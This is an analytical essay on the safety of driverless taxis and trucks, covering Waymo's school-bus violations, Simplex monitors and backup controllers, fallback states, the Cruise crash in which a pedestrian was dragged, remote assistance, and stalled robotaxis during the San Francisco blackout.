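Some events may not have occurred in those 271 million miles. Koopman wants companies to plan for hurricanes and earthquakes even if they have never been through one. Because the cars in a fleet share the same software, a single error could affect hundreds of them on the same day, which the average rate per mile would not predict.

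### A known gap that stayed open

The table of surprises was based on the assumption that every fix works. Waymo's trouble with school buses is a good test of this, because the company knew about the problem and had a strong incentive to solve it.

In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta passed a school bus that had stopped with its stop arm extended. Waymo's fleet was then driving about 2 million miles a week, so NHTSA inferred from this one incident that there had probably been others. School districts soon reported more.

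Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its software had a feature to keep the cars from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. An August update changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make it drive on to get out of the way. Each part made some sense by itself, and the feature had not caused this behaviour before the update.

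Waymo installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions linked to the fault. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses.

Waymo's cars continued to pass Austin's school buses illegally. In early December, the school district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses of different makes for a four-hour session, to which Waymo brought two cars. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* quotes the company as saying the work included collecting data on different light patterns. But in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the district's transport director said there were "another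 two or three violations" afterwards. By mid-January 2026, the district had counted 24 in total.

One of the January incidents had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a car that stopped correctly for a bus in Austin and asked a remote worker whether the bus had active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. No change to the feature that Waymo blamed in the recall would have prevented this.

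Atlanta's schools told Education Week that they had recorded nine violations since May 2025, which was before the August software release. If any of the nine happened before the release, it was not the only cause of the violations.

Koopman speculates that part of the difficulty comes from end-to-end machine learning, in which one large network learns most of the driving task. Engineers may struggle to work out which new training data will remove an unwanted behavior from such a network. Waymo, however, describes the original fault as a conflict between two features. The incidents are also consistent with a simpler explanation, that several different faults can make a vehicle pass a stopped school bus. A log that records them all as "passes a stopped school bus" will make the Good-Turing estimate too low, because it will count a new fault as a repeat of an old one.

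The problem may have eased since then. *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (Talk1370) reported another illegal pass in Austin on 25 March 2026. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since that month (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*), though schools were on summer holiday for part of that period. NHTSA's review of the 2025 fix covers 2,895 vehicles (Claims Journal, 2026, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*).

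Human drivers often pass stopped buses illegally too. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, and five other vehicles passed the same bus as the Waymo car in the January incident. A fair comparison would require knowing how often Waymo's cars and human drivers each encounter a stopped bus. Waymo could be better than human drivers at stopping for buses and still have failed to fix a problem it said it had fixed.

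Failed fixes also make the reduction in surprises smaller than the earlier calculation suggests. With a Good-Turing estimate of 20%, perfect fixes for every known kind of surprise would reduce the total by a factor of 5. If the fixes failed to prevent a quarter of the known kinds of surprises, 40% of the original total would remain, a reduction by a factor of only 2.5.

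## Machine fallbacks: monitors, backup controllers and safe stops

Lists and fixes will not cover every surprise. A driverless taxi therefore needs an onboard system that can notice when the automation is in trouble, take control and bring the vehicle to safety, as the driver did. Engineers have a well-established design for this, originally developed for conventional control systems.

### A simple backup for a complex controller

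Lui Sha of the University of Illinois pioneered the design, known as Simplex. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) applies a recent version, which he helped develop, to driverless cars. A Simplex system has a complex controller for ordinary work, which may contain learned components that nobody can fully verify, and a backup controller that is simple enough to verify and does little except keep the system safe. A run-time monitor switches control between them.

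Many times a second, the monitor checks the command that the complex controller proposes. It predicts the result of following that command for one more cycle and calculates whether the backup could still keep the system safe from there. If so, the monitor lets the command through; otherwise, the backup takes over at once.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary object, and its backup can only brake in a straight line at 4 m/s². The check and the brakes together take 0.3 seconds to respond. With speed v, delay t and deceleration a, the backup needs:

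distance = v × t + v²/(2a) = 20 × 0.3 + 20²/(2 × 4) = 56 metres

The monitor must switch to the backup before the gap falls below 56 metres, even though nothing has gone wrong yet and the complex controller may be about to change lanes. If it switches only at 40 metres, then even with a fully working backup the car will hit the object at about 41 km/h.

The states from which the backup can recover form its recoverable region, and the design depends on knowing where that region ends. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) starts with every state from which the backup can stabilise the system, then removes those that violate a safety constraint. Engineers must also make sure that the backup keeps the system within the remaining states, because a path between two safe states can cross an unsafe one.

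*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two ways to check whether a backup controller can still keep the system safe. An explicit monitor compares the current state with a set of safe states calculated in advance, while an implicit one simulates the backup's manoeuvre from the current state. The automatic ground-collision avoidance system on some fighter jets uses an implicit monitor. It keeps projecting a recovery manoeuvre and flies it if the jet would otherwise hit the ground. Some other designs never switch controllers, but adjust the command just enough to keep the system safe.

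A check must also finish in time to be useful. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), the checks that need the least computation look only one control period ahead and can be too restrictive. Some designs run a longer calculation only when the quick check fails. Others check whole sequences of commands and use a stored safe manoeuvre if time runs out.

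The system also needs a rule for switching back to the complex controller. If it switches back too soon, it may flip between the two controllers and become unstable, even though each is stable by itself. To prevent this, *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* keeps the backup in control for a minimum period, called the dwell time.

These fallbacks do not replace work at design time. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a scheme in which testing supplies the monitor's alarm thresholds and verification supplies the properties the monitor enforces.

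### What the guarantee costs

To find obstacles in a way that engineers can verify, Bansal and colleagues build on an earlier design called Perception Simplex, whose monitor uses a classical geometric method on lidar data instead of a neural network. Its designers could prove that it will detect any obstacle at distance x whose height y satisfies:

y ≥ kx + b

The constants k and b depend on the sensor and the settings. With invented values of 0.01 for k and 0.2 metres for b, the monitor is certain to find an object half a metre high only within 30 metres. The guarantee would therefore limit the car in the earlier example to about 52 km/h, the highest speed at which it is sure to stop in that distance.

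Perception Simplex can detect an obstacle but not identify it, and its only response is a full stop. Bansal and colleagues say this can reduce performance substantially even when the learned components are working well. In their version, the monitor sends the complex controller the constraint its command would violate, and the controller generates another command. The car carries out the new command if it passes the check; otherwise, the backup takes over.

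The second attempt doesn't weaken the guarantee, because every command that reaches the wheels has either passed the check or come from the backup. The proof depends on three assumptions. The check must never pass an unsafe command. The car must start in a state from which the backup always has a safe action that leads to another such state. And the monitor must operate in conditions for which its designers validated it. This last assumption may not hold in unforeseen situations. If a new kind of spray or dust scatters the lidar beams, the proof may no longer apply, and the monitor may be unable to detect this.

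Bansal and colleagues also let the monitor use the lane markings detected by the learned system, although safety standards normally forbid this. They argue that this is acceptable if lane detection and obstacle detection don't depend on each other. Mistakes in lane detection can then affect the monitor, but they could already have misled the car's planning software.

### The reliability argument of Littlewood and Rushby

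A situation that is hard for one system is often hard for its backup. Multiplying their failure rates is valid only if the failures are independent, so it can underestimate how often both fail. If each system fails once in 10,000 hours, multiplying gives a rate of only one joint failure in 100 million hours.

Bev Littlewood and John Rushby found a way round this, which Rushby outlines in his talk on autonomous aircraft. They describe the monitor by the probability that it has no faults at all, instead of by a failure rate. A monitor without faults never fails, however difficult the situation, so a dangerous failure requires the complex system to fail and the monitor to be faulty:

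chance of a dangerous failure per hour ≤ f × (1 − p)

Here f is the chance that the complex system fails in a given hour, and p is the probability that the monitor has no faults. The result is an upper limit because it assumes that a faulty monitor would miss every failure. If f is 1 in 10,000 and p is 0.999, the limit is one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. To reach the airliner target of one in a billion with the same complex system, the engineers would have to be 99.999% sure the monitor has no faults.

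Rushby thinks high confidence in a monitor is possible because checking is much easier than doing. A monitor can also have explicit requirements, such as when an airplane's wheels should be up or down. He suggests that each industry write its rules for safe operation in a logical form, starting from sources such as the FAA's handbooks and the Highway Code, and update them after every incident. He also points to expert systems, an earlier attempt to put experts' knowledge into rules, as a warning.

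The formula depends on several assumptions. The safety requirements must be right, because a monitor with no faults will still enforce a bad rule. The monitor also needs an accurate picture of the situation. If low sun blinds the only camera, a monitor with no faults in its program can still miss a pedestrian. The doubts about the two systems must be independent, and they aren't if one team misunderstood the same hazard when specifying both. Finally, the monitor must have a safe action it can start.

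The formula leaves out false alarms, although Rushby calls them a danger as well as a nuisance. He believes that monitors of this kind would surely have prevented the Uber crash in Tempe. But Uber had delayed the car's braking because of false alarms, and a monitor can prevent crashes only if its false alarms are tolerable enough for the operator to leave it on.

### Noticing unfamiliar inputs

Specifying how a car should recognise that a scene is unlike anything in its training data is harder than stating a rule about stopping distance. Rushby suggested having a second learning system build a compact description of the training inputs, then measuring how far each new input lies from that description. The monitor could also check that the car's interpretation changes smoothly. If successive images produce "stop sign, stop sign, stop sign, birdcage, stop sign", the birdcage is probably a mistake.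 When he proposed this in 2018, Rushby had no evidence that it worked.

Another method trains several networks on the same task and treats disagreement between them as a warning. Bansal and colleagues say this can flag unreliable outputs but provides no firm guarantee. The networks may all make the same mistake with confidence, especially if they were trained on the same data.

A detector that does well on a benchmark can still raise too many false alarms on a road. Researchers often set a detector to accept 95% of familiar inputs, then count how many unfamiliar ones it also accepts. A camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 36,000 an hour, so rejecting 5% of familiar pictures would produce 1,800 false alarms an hour. Engineers can require an alarm to last for a second or more before the car reacts, but this removes only some of the false alarms because successive pictures of one scene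 tend to produce the same error.

Even a far better detector may do more harm than good. Suppose a car meets one unfamiliar situation in 10,000 hours, and one in ten of these causes harm if nothing intervenes. A detector catches 90% of them and the car then stops safely, which prevents 0.09 harmful events per 10,000 hours. But the detector also raises a false alarm once in 100 hours, and one in 1,000 of the resulting stops causes harm. That adds 0.1 harmful events over the same period, slightly more than the detector prevents. (These numbers are invented, and a gentler response to an alarm, such as slowing down, could reverse the result.)

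A system can sometimes respond to an object without recognising it. Marron and colleagues suggest describing things by their properties instead of forcing each one into a known class. A system that has never encountered a snake could still treat it as dangerous if its definition of a dangerous animal includes anything alive that has big eyes, has big teeth or can crawl. Designers need to choose these properties carefully, because this definition would also classify a baby as dangerous.

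### Stopping, limping home and carrying on

Once a fallback starts, it has to leave the vehicle in some condition. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, distinguish fallbacks by how much the vehicle can still do:

- **Fail-safe:** the vehicle goes straight to a safe state, usually a standstill.
- **Fail-degraded:** it continues with restrictions, for example by slowing down and pulling onto the shoulder.
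- **Fail-operational:** redundant equipment keeps it working at full performance.

One vehicle can use different fallbacks for different faults. Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had five "degraded states". They appear in an investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities commission:

| State | What is wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless fault that needs servicing | Works for the rest of the shift |
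| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes the trip, under stricter limits if necessary, and returns for repair |
| 3 | A fault that puts its ability to drive at risk | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually on a secondary system and steers clear of places such as intersections |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

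As a car loses more of its functions, it has less choice about where to stop. Even a stop in a traffic lane can count as a minimal risk condition. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite the name, the remaining risk doesn't have to be the lowest available.

A stop that is reasonable for one car may be a bad idea for a whole fleet. Koopman and Widen describe a mass stranding of robotaxis that their operator blamed on a mobile network overloaded by a nearby concert, which wasn't on the street the cars blocked. Koopman and Widen also asked what an earthquake or a power cut would do. San Francisco had a blackout the following year.

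In *From Hazard Analysis to Hazard Mitigation Planning*, Gleirscher and Kugele (2018) set the more demanding goal that the vehicle can always reach the "safest possible state" for the hazards present. Their planner tracks whether each hazard is inactive, active, mitigated or already part of an accident. Ten hazards with four phases each give more than a million combinations, so engineers have to simplify the model before a car can use it.

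In their scheme, one state ranks above another only if it is at least as good for every hazard. This rule settles easy choices, but if pulling over gets the car out of traffic and creates another danger, neither state ranks above the other. The planner then has to weigh how likely and how severe the possible accidents are, so it needs information about the other danger.

### Transferability

Showing that a fallback works is harder than including one in a design document. Shinde and colleagues, three of whom work for the driverless-truck company Torc Robotics, propose measuring transferability, which is how well a vehicle can pass control from its main driving system to a fallback and reach a minimal risk condition in time, without creating new hazards. They suggest reporting it alongside controllability, the ISO 26262 score that depends on a driver.

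The time limit is the fault-tolerant time interval, the same standard's term for how long a fault can last before it becomes dangerous. If this interval is eight seconds, and braking to a stop from 100 km/h at 4 m/s² takes about seven, the system has about one second to detect the fault and start braking.

Transferability has four classes, with T0 the best:

| Class | Fallback | Where the vehicle ends up |
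|---|---|---|
| T0 | Seamless, with full redundancy | Consistently in a minimal-risk location |
| T1 | Reliable, with reduced performance | On the shoulder or in another safe place |
| T2 | Works only in some conditions | Possibly stopped in its lane |
| T3 | Missing, too late or itself dangerous | Somewhere unsuitable or undefined |

A manufacturer claiming a class would have to state the driving conditions, the type of fault, the time limit and the number of tests. It would also have to use the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate. By the rule of three, 300 tests without a failure show a success rate of at least 99%, and 3,000 show at least 99.9%. Those tests would cover only one type of fault in one set of conditions.

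The most useful part of the proposal is the gap between designed and achievable transferability:

gap = achievable class − designed class

Lower numbers are better, so a positive gap means the fallback does worse than it was designed to. For example, a truck designed to reach the shoulder (T1) may have to stop in its lane (T2) where construction barriers block the shoulder. The gap is then 1, and the manufacturer should qualify its claim, test further or keep the truck off such roads. Shinde and colleagues would treat a claim with a gap of 2 or more as invalid for those conditions.

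They also want to score how well other road users can predict the vehicle, because a truck that stops in time to deal with its own fault may still surprise the driver behind it. Under their example scoring rule, a T1 fallback with the least predictable behaviour would get the worst overall rating. They report no vehicle tests and leave the thresholds for each class to be worked out for each type of vehicle and situation.

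### The Cruise robotaxi that pulled over

The San Francisco robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian while pulling over on 2 October 2023 belonged to Cruise. The company hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering consultancy Exponent did the technical analysis. The published report is partly redacted but describes in detail how a fallback manoeuvre did harm.

The empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan drove through an intersection side by side. A pedestrian had entered the crosswalk ahead against the signal and stopped in the Nissan's lane.

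| Time from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 s | The pedestrian lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 s | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer |
| 0 s | It hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph and runs over her |
| 1.78 s | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It starts moving again to pull over |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch between its wheel speeds triggers a degraded state |
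| 8.8 s | It stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided the pedestrian by braking as soon as she landed in its lane, although a human driver probably couldn't have reacted fast enough. The second movement is harder to excuse, because Exponent thought that an attentive driver would have realised there had been an impact and investigated before driving on.

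The car's software chose its response according to where the collision had occurred. After a frontal impact like this one, it would have made an emergency stop. But just before the impact, the lidar sensors it relied on could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact, which called for a stop in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not classify the position as a place to stop. Either a correct diagnosis or a correct map would probably have kept the car still.

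Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that contributed to the crash. Cruise's software treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person, so its failure to keep identifying the pedestrian did not cause the second movement. Treating objects this way was a sensible precaution against unfamiliar ones, but it couldn't make up for the software's error about where she was.

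A much less specific check did work. The pedestrian's body was resisting the car's motion, and one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others. The software did not identify the cause, but the mismatch was enough to make the car stop. Without this check, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

Koopman concludes that a car should not move after a collision until it has located everyone nearby, including anyone underneath it. He thinks it should also wait briefly for remote help. Cruise's remote assistants connected within about five seconds, but the car was already pulling over. Koopman suspects that criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic had encouraged Cruise to move its cars out of the way quickly. Waiting would sometimes block a lane for longer, but only after collisions, which are rare.

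California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because the company had failed to disclose the pullover, according to the DMV. Cruise also recalled 950 vehicles.

On the transferability scale, the pullover was probably designed as T1 and performed as T3, a gap of 2. Cruise could have used the scale to foresee this problem only if someone had tested the manoeuvre with a person under the car. Staff later called the sequence of events an "insane hypothetical", so it seems unlikely that anyone had planned such a test.

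### When stopping is not an option

A Simplex backup needs a set of states in which it can keep the system safe indefinitely. For a car, that is usually a standstill. An airplane can fly level only until its fuel runs out, so its fallback eventually has to land it.

The longer a system must rely on its backup, the more reliable that backup must be. If a backup fails on average once in 10,000 hours of use, a car that needs it for a ten-second stop has about a 1 in 3.6 million chance of losing it before the car has stopped. An airliner that needs it for three hours to reach the nearest runway has about a 1 in 3,300 chance of losing it on the way, which is more than a thousand times higher.

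The backup also has more to do when there is no pilot. Ground-collision avoidance in a fighter jet can be simple because the pilot resumes flying afterwards. Without one, the automation would have to handle the problems Rushby lists, which are inconsistencies, limits on its authority and unforeseen situations, and then navigate and land. Garmin's Autoland limits the task by landing as soon as it can and relying on other aircraft to keep clear. But an airliner with unknown damage might need a backup nearly as complex as the system it replaces, which would be harder to verify than a rule for braking in a straight line.

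### Adapting instead of stopping

Stopping can also be the wrong response for ground vehicles. The Japanese motorists who turned round to escape the tsunami would have been in serious danger if their cars had instead stopped in a minimal risk condition.

Sifakis proposes adaptive control, in which the system keeps revising both its aims and its knowledge of itself. His controller has three functions. Consider an invented taxi whose brakes overheat on a long descent:

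- **Learning:** the software compares the braking it gets with the braking it expected, and lowers its estimate of how fast the taxi can slow down.
- **Objective management:** using a model with the new estimate, it compares the available aims, such as finishing the trip at low speed or letting the brakes cool in a lay-by, and picks the best.
- **Planning:** it works out the route and speeds for that aim.

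The taxi repeats the process as conditions change, so nobody has to write a separate requirement for overheated brakes. Sifakis and his colleagues have used the approach in systems that run critical and less important services together. The controller in those systems first reserves enough resources for the critical services and then shares out the rest, which is a much simpler problem than driving on a public street.

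In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Marron and colleagues list abilities, including probing, that could help a machine in a situation nobody planned for. If an unknown object blocks a delivery vehicle's path in a factory yard, the vehicle could compare it with images online and nudge it gently to find out whether it is an empty box. Probing is suitable only when the test itself is harmless, so a robotaxi shouldn't drive forward to find out what is underneath it.

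They also want machines to monitor their own state and the results of their actions. At a 2015 robotics competition, a robot stepped out of a vehicle that was apparently still moving, began to shake and fell over. It might have stayed upright if it had sensed either the movement or the shaking and changed its plan. The Cruise car's wheel-speed check similarly detected that an action was not having its normal effect.

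Another suggestion is for a car to copy the vehicles around it. If its lane is empty while a long queue fills the next one, the empty lane is probably blocked, and the car should join the queue. This might help at a closed freeway lane, but it could spread mistakes through a fleet whose cars copy one another.

A machine should have alternatives ready too. A driverless taxi that can't complete a trip could take its passenger to a train station instead of abandoning them. A machine should also accept unrequested help, such as a passer-by's warning of danger ahead.

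Marron and colleagues call the list preliminary. They compiled it from discussions with scientists and professionals and added to it after a workshop for students. They haven't tested whether machines with these abilities handle unexpected situations better.

### Checking a system that changes itself

The main objection to adaptive behaviour is that it makes a system harder to verify. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report on a series of workshops, points out that engineers can trace the cause of a failure more easily if a system always does the same thing in the same state. If a taxi has learned something since it made a mistake, it may not repeat the mistake when engineers try to reproduce it. The report also calls for safety arguments to be updated as a system's surroundings change, and for an adaptive system they would also have to cover changes in the system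 itself.

Sifakis recognises the problem and notes that aircraft makers stockpile enough microprocessors for about 50 years of production so that the approved hardware never has to change. As a compromise, he proposes recording, at every step of the design, which properties the engineers have guaranteed and which the system must monitor and enforce for itself.

With Simplex, engineers can let the complex controller adapt while keeping the monitor and the backup fixed. The controller's commands must still pass the same check, whatever it learns.

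But a fixed check can become wrong. The monitor in the first example switched at 56 metres, a distance based on the car braking at 4 m/s². If hot brakes can manage only 3 m/s², the car needs about 73 metres, and the monitor switches 17 metres too late. The monitor therefore needs the new braking estimate, but an estimate that is too optimistic could also make it switch too late. Engineers could allow learning to make the monitor stricter, but never more lenient than its approved setting. That would preserve the original margin but cause more unnecessary stops whenever the estimate is too pessimistic.

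This solution still requires a backup that is safe in the situation at hand. There may be no verified action to switch to when a tsunami is approaching or an airliner has lost its airspeed readings. The choice is then between an unverified adaptive response and a simple one that engineers already know is inadequate.

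## Remote assistance: a person at a distance

When a driverless taxi's software cannot interpret a scene and finds no suitable automatic response, it can still request help from a remote worker. Robotaxi and driverless-truck companies employ people in operations centres to answer these requests over a data link. This raises h, the chance in the harm-rate formula that a person recovers the situation, back above zero. How far it rises depends on what those people are allowed to do, how quickly they can do it, and how many vehicles need them at once.

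### Advice and control

The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of rules the state approved in April 2026, defines two jobs. A remote assistant gives a vehicle information, advice or a revised goal when the vehicle meets a situation it cannot manage, or alerts the vehicle that it needs to stop safely. A remote driver does some or all of the driving in real time, including steering and braking.

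Delay matters much more to a remote driver than to a remote assistant. A car at 50 km/h travels seven metres in half a second, so a remote driver sees the road late, and their corrections reach the car even later. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven American companies, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A remote assistant can take longer than that to answer whether a road is closed.

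Most of the companies rule out remote driving. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that its staff cannot steer, brake or accelerate a truck. Tesla's staff may take direct control as a last resort, but only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped, and at no more than 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for prompting a stopped car to move at 2 mph onto the shoulder of a fast road. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training.

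### From the car's doubt to the person's answer

According to Waymo, when one of its cars comes up behind a van that may be parked or waiting in traffic, the software can send a question to a remote agent. Waymo's system assigns the question to a free agent whom the company has certified for that type of request. The agent looks at the scene and answers the question or suggests a path round the van. The software then checks the suggestion against what the sensors detect, and may use it, delay it or reject it. In one of Waymo's videos, a car delays taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it.

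The whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average, according to Waymo's letter to Markey. The car keeps driving itself in the meantime, and Waymo reports that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent replies. Waymo's agents do not watch the cars between requests.

Transmission accounts for little of the time it takes to get an answer. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those in the Philippines. Markey's office criticised the longer delay, but an extra tenth of a second in each direction hardly matters when a person needs several seconds to understand the picture. The longest time a car might wait for an answer matters more, and Waymo's letter doesn't give it.

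In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. Their workload is unclear because all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles need help. The staffing figures set only a loose upper limit on how often agents can help. Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock provides about 11,800 hours of work a week. Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles a week, or 340 miles per hour of agents' work. If agents were never idle, a car could get help about every six miles if each answer took a minute, or about every mile if each took ten seconds.

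### Koopman's four conditions

Koopman argued in 2026 that remote assistants are essential to safety and that companies are wrong to present them as an optional "phone a friend". He thinks robotaxis are not currently viable for general use without such help, except within very narrow limits. For the help to work, four conditions have to hold:

1. **The car knows when to ask.** Machine learning tends to be overconfident about unfamiliar inputs, and a car that is confidently wrong doesn't send a request.
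2. **The assistant understands the scene.** A live picture may not be enough. The assistant may need to see whether a pedestrian on the ground tripped or was struck, or whether the car passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back.
3. **The assistant has the time and authority to act.** Understanding a complicated scene may take tens of seconds, and company policy may forbid moving the car remotely.
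4. **Mistakes are rare.** The car often has no way to correct a wrong answer, so companies need to train, qualify and monitor the people who give them.

Remote assistance works only if every condition is met, so the success rates multiply. In an invented example, a car asks for help in 90% of the situations where it needs it. The assistant understands 95% of those, has the time and authority to deal with 90% of what remains, and handles 99% of the final group correctly. The resulting h is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.76. This arrangement therefore fails in about 24 situations out of 100, compared with one for the driver in the earlier example. To match that driver, each of the four rates would have to be about 99.75%.

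Koopman writes that every robotaxi incident in the news is, in a real sense, a failure of one of the four conditions. This is nearly true by definition, because any mistake a car makes without requesting help counts as a failure to request it. The list still helps locate the fault. In the Cruise crash, for example, the assistants connected too late to stop the car from pulling over, which was a failure of the third condition.

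The Waymo car in Austin drove past a school bus because the remote agent wrongly answered "No", which was a failure of the fourth condition. Markey's office asked whether the agent lacked an American driving licence or saw an outdated picture. Neither seems likely, because the NTSB found that the agent was in Novi, Michigan, and that the bus's stop arms were still extended when the car drove on. The investigators have not yet determined the cause.

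### Whether the car is still the driver

The companies say that the automated system remains the driver throughout. Waymo describes a request for help as an extra safeguard that a car may use even when it could confidently proceed. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. In 2025, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme and confirmed that it followed the industry's best-practice guide for remote assistance.

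They also point out that the software can reject bad advice. That works when the advice is a path and the sensors can detect something in the way, but less well when the advice is a fact. The car in Austin requested help with the bus's signals because its software was uncertain about them, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. Koopman gives the similar example of a car that requests help determining whether a traffic light is red.

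Outsiders cannot easily judge how rare such mistakes are. Waymo suspends an agent's certification immediately after a mistake, requires retraining, and recertifies all agents every six months. But it declined to give Markey details of incidents that remote assistance had contributed to, saying they were confidential.

Koopman and the companies may be using "safe" in different senses. A car waiting for advice can avoid hitting anything and still cause trouble by waiting in the wrong place. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith applies this to SAE's levels in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a response to a day on which many cars waited at once. In his view, a system is properly Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits. A system that simply pauses in a traffic lane, where a human driver would not, is arguably Level 3.

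### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation contributed to a power cut across nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers are supposed to do, but a car sometimes asked a remote assistant to confirm that it could go, and waited for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new.

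The timeline below combines Waymo's (2026) filing to California's utilities commission with *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's emergency services.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Waymo's cars begin to meet dark signals, at first without notable trouble |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic, and have to move it |
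| About 3:00 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out; a stopped Waymo car delays its arrival by 40 minutes |
| 5:32 pm | Firefighters set out for another fire, and a Waymo car blocks one of their units |
| 5:53 pm | A dispatcher trying to get that car moved is still on hold with Waymo |
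| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up the recall |
| 6:00–8:00 pm | The city receives the most reports of trouble with driverless cars |

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of them were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the state's definition of needing outside help. The car drove on after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the others. (SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, mistakenly describes the stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars.) Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so dark signals led to a long stop at most about one time in four.

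Waymo's emergency phone line was overloaded too. City dispatchers called it 31 times, for a total of more than two and a half hours. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The dispatchers were also handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. Stopped Waymo cars blocked public transport at least seven times and held up one vehicle for 41 minutes. The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday.

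SFMTA warns that these records are incomplete and that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout. The backlog cannot explain the car at the substation, which was in the way more than two hours before the surge that Waymo describes.

Tesla (2026) told the commission that its cars, which had drivers using driver-assistance software, completed every ride that day. Tesla is a competitor with an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because a driver at a dark traffic signal could decide when to go without waiting in a queue for advice.

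Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo refused to disclose how many cars had stalled, calling the number a trade secret. Waymo released its figures three weeks later. At a city hearing on 2 March, the company apologised and agreed that it relied too much on emergency crews to move its cars. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* quotes its representative Sam Cooper: "Absolutely we did not perform well in that regard". Waymo still would not give the supervisors its ratio of remote staff to cars.

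### Staffing for an ordinary day and a bad one

A simple calculation shows how a service that normally copes can fail so quickly:

people busy = cars × requests per car per minute × minutes per request

In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, each car asks for help once every two hours, and each request takes one person one minute. On average, 1,000 × 1/120 × 1, or about 8 people, are busy at a time. Requests sometimes arrive close together, so the company puts 20 people on duty. If the cars' requests are independent of one another, all 20 will be busy less than 0.1% of the time, so a car will almost never have to wait.

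Then the power fails, and every car needs help every two minutes. The company now needs 1,000 × 1/2 × 1, or 500 people. Its 20 people can answer 20 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer about once every 50 minutes and waits for about 48 of them. At any moment, about 960 of the 1,000 cars are standing still.

These numbers are for cars that always wait for an answer and cannot resolve the question alone, so they exaggerate what happened in San Francisco. But they show why a shared fallback fails when a common cause makes many cars need help at once. Sharing 20 people among 1,000 cars saves the company money, and it works only because the cars usually need help at different times. If every car had a driver, each would have a person available however many needed help at once. With remote assistance, h falls as more cars need help.

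Spreading the work across cities helps only when a problem in one city affects a small part of the fleet. Waymo had a little over 2,500 cars at the time, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, so the 829 in the blackout area were almost a third of its fleet.

The same event can also make help harder to provide. A power cut may take down mobile networks as well as traffic lights, and crews sent to retrieve stalled cars may get stuck in the traffic behind them. Smith noticed in pictures from the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering requests in the order they arrived would not necessarily clear such a jam, because the car at the front has to move first. Smith suspects that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can make delays grow even faster than a staff shortage would.

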